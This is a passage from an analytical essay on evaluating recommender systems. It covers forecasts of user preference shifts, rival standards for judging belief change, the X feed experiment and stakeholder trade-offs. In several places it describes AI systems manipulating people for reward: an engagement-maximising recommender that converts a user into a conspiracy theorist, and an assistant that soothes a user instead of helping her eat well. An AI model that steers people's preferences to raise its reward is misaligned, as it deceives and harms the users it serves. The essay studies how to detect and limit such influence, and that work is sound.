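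They suggest two reference points for safe preferences. One is the user's initial preferences, which makes any change look suspicious. They call this very crude, since people often change their minds for good reasons. The other is how her preferences would have changed under a recommender that picked items at random, changes they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would compare her with a version of herself who could see and consider everything on the platform. A random feed is a practical substitute that at least stops the recommender from steering her.

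### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues created simulated users so that they could check the forecasts against true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users tended to adopt preferences that their recent feeds would satisfy, and they chose most consistently when their preferences were near 270°. The researchers deliberately chose this set-up so that a recommender could get more engagement by manipulating users' preferences towards 270°.

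The long-horizon system pushed users strongly towards one region of the circle, and the short-horizon system did so less strongly. Under the random feed, preferences drifted the other way. The researchers also trained versions of both systems with a penalty for departing from the two reference points. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The combined score is the sum of these three totals, apart from rounding.

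| System | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its items had a slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. D, measured from initial preferences, is 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57 for the long-horizon system and 3.72 for the short-horizon one. An evaluation based only on engagement would have favoured the system that changed its users most.

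The researchers trained the penalised long-horizon system to maximise the combined score, so its high score shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the score measures what is good for users. Its engagement was 30% lower than the ordinary long-horizon system's. The paper describes this loss as slight, though few companies would consider it so small. Compared with the ordinary short-horizon system, the loss was only 8%. The penalised short-horizon system did better than its ordinary version on every measure, including engagement, but the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

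For the penalised long-horizon system, D from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. Users' preferences had changed, and the items suited their old preferences better than their new ones. Yet if D is read literally, this system is safer than one that changes nobody's preferences.

These figures rely on the true rules governing the simulated users, which a real platform would not know. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise, training and scoring the systems using only the model learned from past choices.

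| Long-horizon system trained on the learned model | Estimated combined score | True combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The estimates put the two systems in the right order but made the worse one look more than twice as good as it was. A forecast like this could help a company choose between two designs. It would be much less useful for checking whether a system stays below a fixed limit, because the error was larger for the worse system, which most needed to be stopped.

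### Weak points in the method

The method depends on the choice model, and different preferences can produce identical choices. In the formula above, choices depend on β multiplied by value, so a user with a β of 1 and preferences of (0.8, 1.2) behaves exactly like one with a β of 2 and preferences of (0.4, 0.6). If both users' preferences shift in the same proportion, D is twice as large for the first, but an evaluator could not distinguish the two users however much choice data she had. The simulation avoided this ambiguity by giving all preferences the same overall size.

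Carroll and colleagues tested a moderately wrong choice model. The estimates held up fairly well, and the model predicted choices less accurately, which would let an evaluator notice the error. But an evaluator would have no such sign if the wrong model predicted choices as well as the correct one. For example, someone who opens posts because they infuriate her could make the same choices as someone who enjoys them.

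People may also choose items to influence what they are shown next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, a 2024 experiment with music listeners, found that participants changed which songs they marked as liked and how long they listened to steer later recommendations. A model that treats every choice as a sign of current taste would wrongly infer that their preferences had changed.

The simulated users had to choose something from every feed and could not leave, as real users can. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) use a theoretical model to show that a user who cuts back her use of the recommender when her opinions drift can limit the drift better than one whose habits stay fixed. Simulations that leave out this reaction could overstate the shift in preferences.

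Even an accurate forecast would cover only part of what an evaluation needs. The "preferences" in the model are whatever explains a user's next choice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants from goals, identity and lasting values, and these can conflict. A forecast that a user will choose more political videos does not reveal whether she will believe their claims or feel colder towards the other party. To predict those outcomes, researchers would have to add survey answers to the training data.

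The random feed is a questionable standard too. A random selection from a large platform would be mostly irrelevant to any one person, perhaps in languages she can't read, and she would soon give up. It would also reflect what creators have learned to post under the existing ranking. In the simulation, even the random feed changed people's preferences a lot, so "natural" here means only that no recommender steered the change. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing a new system with a baseline and limiting how much influence it may have, but they accept that the right baseline depends on the context.

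Finally, D does not distinguish harmless learning from manipulation. Suppose the recommender introduces someone to jazz, and she comes to love it. If her preferences change as much as those of the user who was drawn into politics, D is again 0.5. Carroll and colleagues sensibly intend a high D as a reason to investigate, but their penalty discourages the shift before anyone has investigated it. Their 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and finds that all of them either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. Under the most cautious ones, the best action is often to do nothing. Choosing between these objectives also requires deciding whether a person's earlier preferences should have authority over her later ones, and forecasting her preferences cannot settle that question.

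### What has been tried with real users

No published study seems to have applied the full method to real users. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still described using real human data as future work. Experiments since then have tested some of the assumptions separately.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a model of how recommendations affect what Netflix users choose to watch, and a five-week experiment that tested it. The researchers randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each, and recommended a different category, such as films or unscripted shows, more often to each group. A platform could use the same design to check whether its own choice model predicts the effects of a changed feed. The experiment measured what people chose to watch, but not whether their tastes had changed.

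Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a field experiment on a short-video platform that tested a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo attributes this to the recommender learning from the campaign, which revealed strong existing demand for the content it promoted, and changing what it showed. If so, the change in behaviour did not require a change in users' underlying preferences. A forecast that holds the recommender fixed would miss such an effect, so the simulation also has to include how the recommender will retrain on the data it produces.

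Researchers could test forecasts of preference shifts more directly by giving two random groups the same feed at the end of an experiment. They would first record the model's forecast for each group. One group would then use the old recommender for two months while the other used the new one. If both groups then chose from the same items for a week, any systematic difference in their choices must come from a change in the users. Survey questions could help show whether the difference reflects a new taste, a habit or an attempt to steer the feed. Some people would have to use the new system before anyone knew whether it was safe, but far fewer than in a full launch.

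## Standards for judging a change in belief good or bad

Switching on X's algorithm moved people's views on policy and current news by about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Measuring that shift more precisely would not show whether it was good or bad. An evaluator could compare a user's new beliefs with what she thought before, what she would have thought without the system, or what she would endorse on reflection. The evaluator could also ask whether her new beliefs are accurate, whether the system manipulated her, or whether the change is good for society. There is a good argument for each standard, but applying them sometimes leads to different conclusions.

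### The user's earlier preferences

The case for judging a change by the user's earlier preferences is that the system had not yet had a chance to alter them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. If only her final preferences count, the assistant has served her well, but many people would disagree because it did not do what she originally asked.

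But this standard counts every change of mind as a loss, including learning. In another example from the paper, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. An earlier feed may also have strongly shaped a user's earlier preferences.

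A defender of the standard can reply that it should cover people's preferences about how they change (meta-preferences). In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. A news app could ask whether a user wants to hear from people she disagrees with, and a change she asked for would not count against the feed. This helps, but people cannot have preferences about ideas they have never encountered. Some meta-preferences also conflict with the platform's interests, and others, such as a wish to hate one's neighbours more, would be wrong to fulfil.

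### What the user would have thought without the system

People's views can change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If prices rise sharply during an experiment, most participants will probably worry more about inflation, and an evaluator who compares them only with their earlier preferences would wrongly attribute the change to the feed. Comparing them with people who did not have the feed removes this problem. The method described earlier for forecasting preference shifts used a version of this standard, with a random feed as the comparison instead of no feed.

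However, the views someone would have reached without the feed may not be good ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what follows if users would have become more polarised on their own, or moved to the left or right. Suppose a man would have come to believe a false rumour from a partisan television channel, but his feed showed him a correction first. Under this standard, the feed moved him away from the belief he would naturally have reached.

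The comparison is more defensible as a way to assign responsibility. It shows how much of a change the platform caused and should have to answer for, but evaluators need another standard to judge whether the change was welcome. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition of harm that has the same two parts. An action harms someone, on this definition, if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. An experiment can estimate what would have happened without the action, but somebody still has to decide what "better off" means.

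### What the user endorses on reflection

As a third approach, Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change once it has happened. Tastes and opinions often improve with experience, so a person may be better able to judge a change afterwards than before. A feed could then introduce someone to jazz or to a better argument without having to predict that she would like it.

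Unfortunately, the more thoroughly a system changes someone, the more likely she is to approve of the change. Alice is content with her diet, and a convert to a conspiracy theory is usually glad to have learned what she now believes is the truth.

Evaluators can make users' approval of their own changes in belief harder to manufacture by informing users before asking them. For example, researchers could show a random half of participants how their feed had differed from a chronological one, along with the best arguments against their new views, and then ask everyone whether they were happy with how their opinions had changed. If approval were much lower in the informed half, approval given without that information would be poor evidence that the change was good. But someone has to choose the information, and a person with strong new views may dismiss it. A fully informed and impartial version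 of the user would be a better judge, but that person is hypothetical and can't be surveyed.

### Serving preferences that the system can change

Each of these standards could become an instruction to a recommender, telling it to maximise a user's satisfaction as judged by one particular set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues worked out what systems would do if they followed eight such instructions perfectly. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the value of taking an action in a situation. Their model makes this value depend on the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions:

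value of an action = R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

The system's action can change the person's cognitive state, θ, as well as the situation, so the person may value the same recommendation differently before and after. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no strategy is best under every cognitive state the person could reach.

The main example is Bob, to whom a system can show conspiracy theories. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each further one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose showing him nothing counts as 0. Over ten steps, a system that adds up the value Bob gives each step at the time would score −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 by always showing him conspiracy theories, and 0 by leaving him alone. Converting him scores higher than leaving him alone as soon as the system plans at least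 three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can change irreversibly from one to the other. A system that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction will make the change if it can achieve a higher average reward with the changed person than with the unchanged one and its horizon is long enough. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come closest to this objective.

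Judging by initial preferences protects Bob only if he starts using the system before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he starts afterwards, the system will keep him a conspiracy theorist and draw him back if he ever loses interest. This objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become a poet, then keeps him in that life even though he dislikes it.

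The table lists the eight objectives and their weaknesses.

| Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Those she has at the end | Permits any influence that leaves her approving |
| Those she had at the start | Can lock them in, or make her miserable for their sake, as with Derek |
| Those she would have had without the system | Rules out improving on them, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
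| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Requires a value judgment, and can still lead her away from that set |
| All those she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

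Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to allow influence only when it is clearly desirable. A strategy passes if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach:

expected value of the strategy, judged by θ ≥ expected value of doing nothing, judged by θ

From the strategies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one θ without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory.

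That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe someone who finds science programmes tedious until she has watched one, and then loves them. Many people would want the system to show her the first programme. A rule that uses only the numbers can't allow the science programmes and forbid the conspiracy theories. That requires a value judgment about science and conspiracy theories, which has to come from outside the model.

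These examples don't prove that no good objective exists or show how often the failures would occur on a real platform. But better data would not solve the problem, because the model already assumes complete knowledge of people's preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people generally manage to help others in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. The result means that an evaluator can't avoid the argument over values by treating "serving the user" as a neutral standard.

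### Why a feed cannot do nothing

The cautious objectives assume the system has some way of doing nothing. But a feed has to show something, in some order, and even an empty feed would affect what people know. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several possible meanings of "no recommender", including random recommendations, a reverse chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Each could lead users to different views.

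In the experiment on X, people with the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 SD to the right of people with the chronological feed. If the chronological feed counts as doing nothing, the algorithm moved people to the right. If the algorithmic feed counts as doing nothing, because it was X's default, the chronological feed kept people to the left.

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that almost any system in contact with people influences them, and that many systems are useful only because of that influence. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises would be pointless if it left students' beliefs unchanged. Platforms can still limit particular kinds of influence, for instance by not using guesses about a user's politics to rank the posts she sees. To decide which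 kinds to limit, they need a standard for telling good influence from bad.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is a standard that does not depend on whose preferences count. A user who is happy with a false belief about vaccines is still wrong, and her mistake could hurt her whatever her goals are. Accurate beliefs are valuable to people on both sides of a policy dispute, so they can often agree on this standard before they know which side it will favour.

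Many changes in opinion are not about facts, and true statements can mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. A fact-checker would find no errors in what that person says. Similarly, a feed could raise concern about crime using only accurate reports of burglaries.

Evaluators can partly address this problem by testing people's overall picture as well as individual claims. Someone who has read reports of twenty burglaries should still be able to give a reasonable estimate of the burglary rate. Evaluators can also test whether an attitude depends on a factual mistake. If a new feed makes people rank crime higher among their priorities, they could show the official crime figures to a random half of the people on each feed and ask everyone again. If the difference between the feeds disappeared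 among those who saw the figures, the shift probably rested on a mistaken belief. If it remained, people may have come to care more about crime, and testing accuracy can't settle whether they should.

### Manipulation

People who disagree about immigration might still agree that nobody should trick voters into a view on it. A standard based on process builds on this agreement by judging a change in belief by how the system caused it, whatever the person ended up believing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using digital technology to steer people's decisions without their noticing, by targeting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider the damage to autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss.

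Carroll, Chan and colleagues identify four elements that a definition of manipulation by an AI system might include:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system influences people as part of a systematic pattern that serves its objective, and not by accident.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
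- **Harm:** the influence is bad for them.

None of these is easy to establish. A system may have an incentive that it never acts on. One possible sign of intent is that the system adapts to keep its influence, for example by finding a new way to provoke users who have stopped responding to angry headlines. Asking users whether a system influenced them is an unreliable test of covertness, because they may misunderstand how it works and the question may prompt them to say yes.

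Covertness is also the most disputed element. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, offers several counterexamples, including Marianne, a moderate Republican on Twitter. She knows that the algorithm favours emotional posts and that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but she still feels more resentment towards the left after browsing. She seems to have been manipulated, although it would be odd to say that anyone coerced her.

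Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Whether a salesman is manipulating a customer would then depend on how alert the customer is, and governments might conclude that they should educate users and leave manipulators alone.

A defender could treat covertness as a warning sign of manipulation rather than part of its definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes roughly this position, arguing that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes backfires. A proxy is enough for an auditor choosing which systems to investigate, but not for one deciding whether a system broke a rule.

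Klenk's own definition replaces covertness with carelessness: a manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons for doing so. Engagement-based ranking seems to fit this definition well, since it selects posts by predicted reactions, regardless of whether they give readers good reasons for anything. But if such a system aims at anything, it aims at clicks and replies, so it could manipulate people into engaging and change their political views only as a by-product. The definition would also cover a feed of recipes ranked this way. Klenk can accept this, because he does not think manipulation is always wrong and suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly.

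Once evaluators accept that manipulation can be harmless, they have to judge the harm separately, which brings back the disagreement about outcomes that this standard was meant to avoid. The standard works best for extreme cases, such as a system that learns which users are lonely and targets them when they are most upset, because people can condemn that without agreeing on what the users should believe.

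### Consequences for democracy and social peace

All the standards so far concern the person whose beliefs changed, but the change also affects other people. If a user comes to despise her neighbours, they could reasonably object even if she wanted to feel that way, still endorses it on reflection, and reached that view by reading accurate posts that nobody used to manipulate her.

The main difficulty is that people can present their political preferences as predictions about society. Supporters and opponents of stricter border controls may sincerely disagree about whether more concern about immigration will save democracy or destroy it, and no seven-week experiment could settle which side is right.

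Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing in advance outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as threats against officials, political violence or refusal to accept a fair election result. They need to measure these outcomes directly, because in the experiments described earlier, making people warmer towards the other party did not strengthen their support for democratic norms. This narrower standard leaves many changes unjudged, including most changes in policy priorities, and people disagree about whether it should include polarisation.

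### Is polarisation always bad?

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and colleagues describe disagreement as a normal part of democracy that need not do harm. They see a problem when it becomes strong loyalty to one's own group and hostility to the other, which they link to intolerance, lower social trust, difficulty in governing and sometimes violence. They acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for some of these links. One could also hold that hostility is harmful in itself, because people who despise their neighbours and relatives over politics have worse lives even if institutions survive.

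Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, reject the usual focus on polarisation. They argue that political identities largely follow social groups, which have unequal power. When a group with less power demands equality, a group with more may react with hostility, and polarisation rises. They cite the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter, which both provoked a backlash. Researchers often compare the present with a less polarised period, but during that period Southern states denied Black Americans basic political rights, and both national parties generally went along with it. A call for unity in such circumstances can amount to asking people to stop objecting to their unequal treatment.

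Kreiss and McGregor also criticise the feeling thermometer. It measures how far apart two groups feel but not what either group wants, so it can't distinguish hostility towards people who defend white supremacy from hostility towards people who campaign against it. A feed that reduced hostility by hiding posts about police violence would score well in an evaluation based on thermometers. Kreiss and McGregor would prefer platforms to aim for democracy instead of less polarisation, and researchers to look at whether each side accepts political equality.

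This is a strong objection to treating every fall in polarisation as an improvement, but a weaker defence of hostility. Struggles for equality often cause polarisation, but this does not show that mutual dislike helped them succeed, or that most of today's polarisation comes from such struggles. Kreiss and McGregor accept that polarisation becomes a problem when opponents no longer regard each other as legitimate or trust each other to hold free elections. Their alternative also requires someone to decide which movements are democratic. If a platform made this decision, it would be taking sides in some of the most bitter disputes it hosts, but ignoring the question could protect existing inequalities.

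Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, has proposed a position between these two, known as conflict transformation. Hendrix (2021), in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, quotes his aim of "not suppressing or eliminating conflict but moving towards more constructive conflict". A feed would succeed by this standard if users disagreed about policing as much as before but made fewer threats and described each other's views more accurately. Evaluators would therefore need to report issue polarisation separately from hostility and not count a fall in disagreement as a success.

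Kreiss and McGregor's argument still applies to how a platform pursues this aim. They warn that suppressing emotional content can hurt democratic movements, which often use moral language. One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge demoted posts expressing moral outrage, along with insults and threats. A post condemning a police killing might well express outrage without insulting or threatening anyone. An audit could measure whether protest movements lose more reach under such a ranking than the groups they criticise.

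These positions are fairly easy to reconcile, since someone can regard hostility as a real harm and still think that the Civil Rights Act was worth it. People still disagree about whether an evaluator who knows only that hostility rose by two points should presume that something has gone wrong. I think a rise is a good reason to investigate, but the evaluator can't judge whether it was good or bad without knowing what people were fighting about.

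### Applying the standards to X

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is a useful test case because people strongly disagree about the views that changed. T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026) reports that inflation, immigration and crime became more important to users who switched the algorithm on, while education, healthcare and climate became less important. These users averaged 0.43 on a 0-to-1 measure of Republican priorities, compared with 0.38 for people who stayed on the chronological feed. If the scores came in steps of a third, as the published quartiles suggest, the difference is equivalent to about one person in seven swapping one priority for a Republican one. Attitudes to the war in Ukraine also moved towards the Kremlin's position.

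| Standard | Policy priorities | Views on Ukraine | Data still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Probably bad | Probably bad | Answers to the same questions before the switch, and which changes users would welcome |
| Views without the system | X is responsible, relative to a chronological feed | X is responsible, relative to a chronological feed | Results for other feeds and for people who leave X |
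| Endorsement on reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Users' opinions once they know how their feed differed |
| Accuracy | Mostly does not apply | Partly testable | Factual questions about prices, crime and the war |
| Manipulation | Not shown | Not shown | What X trained the system to do, and what users understood about it |
| Consequences | Disputed | Disputed | Effects on votes, policy and democratic norms |

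The judgment based on people's earlier preferences rests on indirect evidence. The researchers asked about partisanship and feelings towards the parties in the first survey, but about priorities and Ukraine only in the final one, so nobody can say how far any individual moved on those topics. However, most of the people whose views shifted had presumably chosen the chronological feed, and they switched because the researchers paid them to.

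Users might judge the shift differently after it has happened. It seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, so many of those affected may have moved towards positions they already found appealing. Users also kept following the conservative accounts they had discovered, which is a weak sign of approval. Their satisfaction with life did not change significantly, but that is little evidence of whether they endorsed their new opinions.

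Accuracy is the only standard that clearly separates the two shifts, because there is no correct ranking of crime and climate change, while some claims about the war are true or false. A lower opinion of Ukraine's president, however, is not a factual error. The fall in posts from news organisations suggests that users may have been less well informed, but the published results include no test of what they knew.

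As for manipulation, participants knew which feed they were using but probably not that it favoured conservative posts and showed less conventional news, so its influence was at least partly covert. This does not show that the system exploited anyone's weaknesses or that anybody at X intended the political effect. Ranking by engagement could have produced that effect by itself.

Under the last standard, people who care mainly about hostility between parties might see little to worry about, because affective polarisation did not change. However, the University of St.Gallen cautions in its summary of the study that political identities may shift more slowly. People who think Western support for Ukraine prevents a wider war would consider the shift in attitudes harmful either way, while people who think this support prolongs the fighting might welcome the shift.

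An evaluator can find out which standard he is using by imagining the same shift in the opposite direction, towards climate policy and support for Ukraine. Judgments based on users' earlier preferences, comparison with a chronological feed, or manipulation would stay the same, because none of them depends on which side gained. If he would condemn the actual shift but welcome the opposite one, he must be relying on accuracy, consequences or his own politics. To defend that difference to someone with opposing politics, he would need evidence about the war or the policies, which the experiment was not designed to provide.

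## Reaching a verdict when stakeholders disagree

People who judge a feed by different standards may still have to decide together whether to keep it. A good procedure can show how much of their disagreement affects the choice, though no procedure can make them agree about values. Two people with very different priorities sometimes prefer the same ranking.

### Who is affected and what they want

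The first step is to list the stakeholders. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*, sort stakeholders into six types and describe each type's goals and how to measure them. The table applies these types to a ranking that adds news to a social media feed.

| Type | Example | Possible goal | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | People who read the feed | Enjoyment, knowledge | Surveys, news quizzes |
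| Item providers | News outlets and other accounts | Reach, income | Views per post |
| Upstream stakeholders | Freelancers who write for the outlets | Payment | Fees |
| Downstream stakeholders | Readers' families and colleagues | Civil conversation | Surveys of non-users |
| System stakeholder | The platform | Revenue, loyal users | Time spent, users who stay |
| Third parties | Election authorities | Informed voters | Knowledge of voting rules |

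The list assumes that each type of stakeholder has a common interest, although users disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with platforms. Whoever draws up the list can also bias it. Stray and colleagues compiled their values for recommender systems with the help of a workshop of professionals. Of the 29 participants who described themselves beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from academic institutions.

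Lack of data can narrow the list further. Burke and colleagues note that recommendation datasets contain almost nothing about anyone except consumers, and that platforms rarely discuss their commercial aims. Platforms also have a reason to tell providers little, because providers who understand a ranking may game it. Evaluators can reduce these problems by publishing the list and inviting objections before they choose measures.

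### A decision rule before the results

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing outcomes after seeing the data, but a verdict also requires deciding how much of one outcome to give up for another. For example, an evaluator could announce that she will recommend a ranking only if polarisation falls significantly after correction for multiple tests and the 95% interval rules out a loss of user experience greater than 0.03 SD.

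In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes but describe no rule for trading them off. How researchers group outcomes can also affect a verdict. The plan listed meaningful connections and experiences on platforms as separate outcomes, but the researchers merged them because the questions came from one survey instrument. Merging them makes sense as measurement, but in a verdict that weighted all outcomes equally, it would cut their combined weight from two tenths to one ninth.

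Fixing a rule in advance requires evaluators to foresee what will matter. If an unexpected harm appears, they may need to make an exception, and they should explain it publicly. A platform can also exploit the process by proposing limits it already knows from private tests that it will meet, so it should disclose those tests before anyone agrees to the rule.

### Results for each group

An average can hide a loss to one group. The table gives the pooled effects of the Challenge's five rankings in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level before correction.

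| Outcome | Everyone | Democrats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027* | −0.026 | −0.032* |
| User experience | −0.038* | −0.050* | −0.015 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | +0.047 | −0.147* |

Republicans could reasonably object to the last row, where the average effect is negligible but people who are not Democrats seem to lose a substantial amount of knowledge. But the evidence for this loss is weaker than it looks, because the statistical model allows the rankings to affect the two groups differently but apparently does not allow the groups to change differently for other reasons. Each survey used new headlines, so if Democrats found the later ones easier, their improvement would appear in the model as an effect of the rankings.

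The standard errors support this suspicion. The gap between the groups has a standard error of 0.050, which is smaller than the 0.057 for the effect on non-Democrats alone. If researchers had compared each group with its own control group and subtracted the results, the gap would have had the larger error. A separate comparison for each party would show whether anyone lost knowledge.

Evaluators should also choose the groups in advance. The Challenge divided participants by party, race and gender for eight survey outcomes, and with 24 comparisons there is a good chance of a false alarm. Evaluators may also miss a serious harm in a small group, because the results are too imprecise for it to reach statistical significance.

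### Weighing polarisation against experience

If only two of the Challenge's outcomes matter, affective polarisation and user experience, an evaluator can first discard any ranking that did worse than another on both. By the point estimates, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation more than "Uprank Bridging" or "Challenging Stereotypes" and harmed user experience less, so nobody who cares only about these two outcomes has a reason to choose either of the other rankings.

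The platforms' default feeds remain an option, because all five rankings made the estimated user experience slightly worse. Whether a ranking beats the default depends on a weight, w, which is the value someone places on one SD of reduced polarisation relative to one SD of user experience:

score = w × fall in polarisation − loss of user experience

The default scores zero, so a ranking beats it if w is greater than the loss divided by the fall.

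| Ranking | Fall in polarisation (SD) | Loss of experience (SD) | Beats the default if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.38 |
| Diverse Approval | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.91 |
| Add News | 0.044 | 0.068 | 1.55 |
| Uprank Bridging | 0.015 | 0.025 | 1.67 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 0.020 | 0.064 | 3.20 |

Add News beats the default only if w, the weight someone gives polarisation relative to experience, is above about 1.55. It beats Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only if w is above 0.052 ÷ 0.002 = 26, and that threshold depends on a difference in polarisation of 0.002 SD, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. Someone with a w of 0.5 and someone with a w of 5 would both choose Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic.

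These thresholds are very uncertain. If the errors in the two outcomes are independent, the 95% interval for the Add News threshold runs from about 0.6 to 6.6. For Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, the upper limit is about 2.7 and the lower limit is below zero, because the ranking may have improved user experience. Someone who weighs the outcomes equally would give this second ranking a score of 0.026, about one standard error above the default. The two rankings had the largest estimated effects on polarisation out of five, so those estimates are probably somewhat too high. Neither effect would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for ten outcomes, but the decline in user experience under Add News would.

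Some stakeholders give depolarisation no weight, perhaps because they think their opponents deserve hostility or only want a pleasant feed themselves. For them, the point estimates favour the default. The loss of experience under Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.053 SD to a gain of 0.021 SD, so that ranking would fail the test for ruling out losses above 0.03 SD. If the ranking causes no loss, researchers would need about three times as many participants for an 80% chance of passing.

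The platforms' interests complicate the choice. The same ranking cut time on Facebook by about 7% and raised time on X by about 16%. If the companies care only about time, X would prefer this ranking and Meta would prefer the default. Using the ranking only on X might then be an option that no party ranks below the default, although the experiment did not measure how much each platform contributed to the fall in polarisation.

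Searching for an option that every party accepts can be unfair, because it compares each option with the current feed and lets any party veto a change. Whoever benefits most from the current feed has the least reason to compromise. A company can also exaggerate its losses to block an option.

Varying w avoids giving anyone a veto, but it assumes that the outcomes and their units are sensible. A standard deviation measures how much people differ, which need not reflect how much a change matters. If a population's polarisation scores varied half as much, the same change would count as twice as many standard deviations. An evaluator can also favour one side by measuring its concern in several overlapping ways and giving each measure its own weight.

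The ranking also has weights. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic gave fearmongering a weight of −1/6 and moral outrage −1/18. Protest movements that object to penalising moral outrage could ask researchers to test a version without that penalty, because a different verdict on the same ranking would not address their objection.

### Asking a representative panel

*Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, the report of a 2024 seminar edited by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, calls weighting results across stakeholders an unresolved problem. It expects the provider to make the final trade-off, ideally in consensus with the other stakeholders. A citizen panel could make this choice less dependent on the provider. Organisers select members of the public at random, usually adjusting the selection so that the panel resembles the population in age, education and politics. Members hear evidence, question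 people on each side, discuss the options and vote.

This is useful for choosing w, because expertise in statistics does not help anyone judge how much unpleasantness a calmer country is worth. The organisers could describe the trade-off in points on a feeling thermometer and numbers of bad experiences. If members settle on a weight before learning which ranking scores better under it, lobbyists will find it harder to influence them.

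Panels are small, however. If 55% of the public would support a ranking after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 has about a 13% chance of producing a majority against it. A group that makes up 5% of the population would be missing from about one in five random panels of 30. Organisers can reserve places for small groups and run several panels independently to see whether they agree.

A panel can also be biased without anyone tampering with the selection. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, and confident speakers may dominate the discussion. The organisers choose the witnesses and the options, so a platform that pays for the panel could leave out the ranking it least wants to adopt. The platform could also ignore the panel's verdict unless it has agreed beforehand to follow it.

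Larger groups can deliberate online. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used bridging to find statements both groups approved of. Peacebuilders have already chosen to look for agreement, so the method might find less agreement among the general public. Someone else would also have to decide any question on which the groups remain split.

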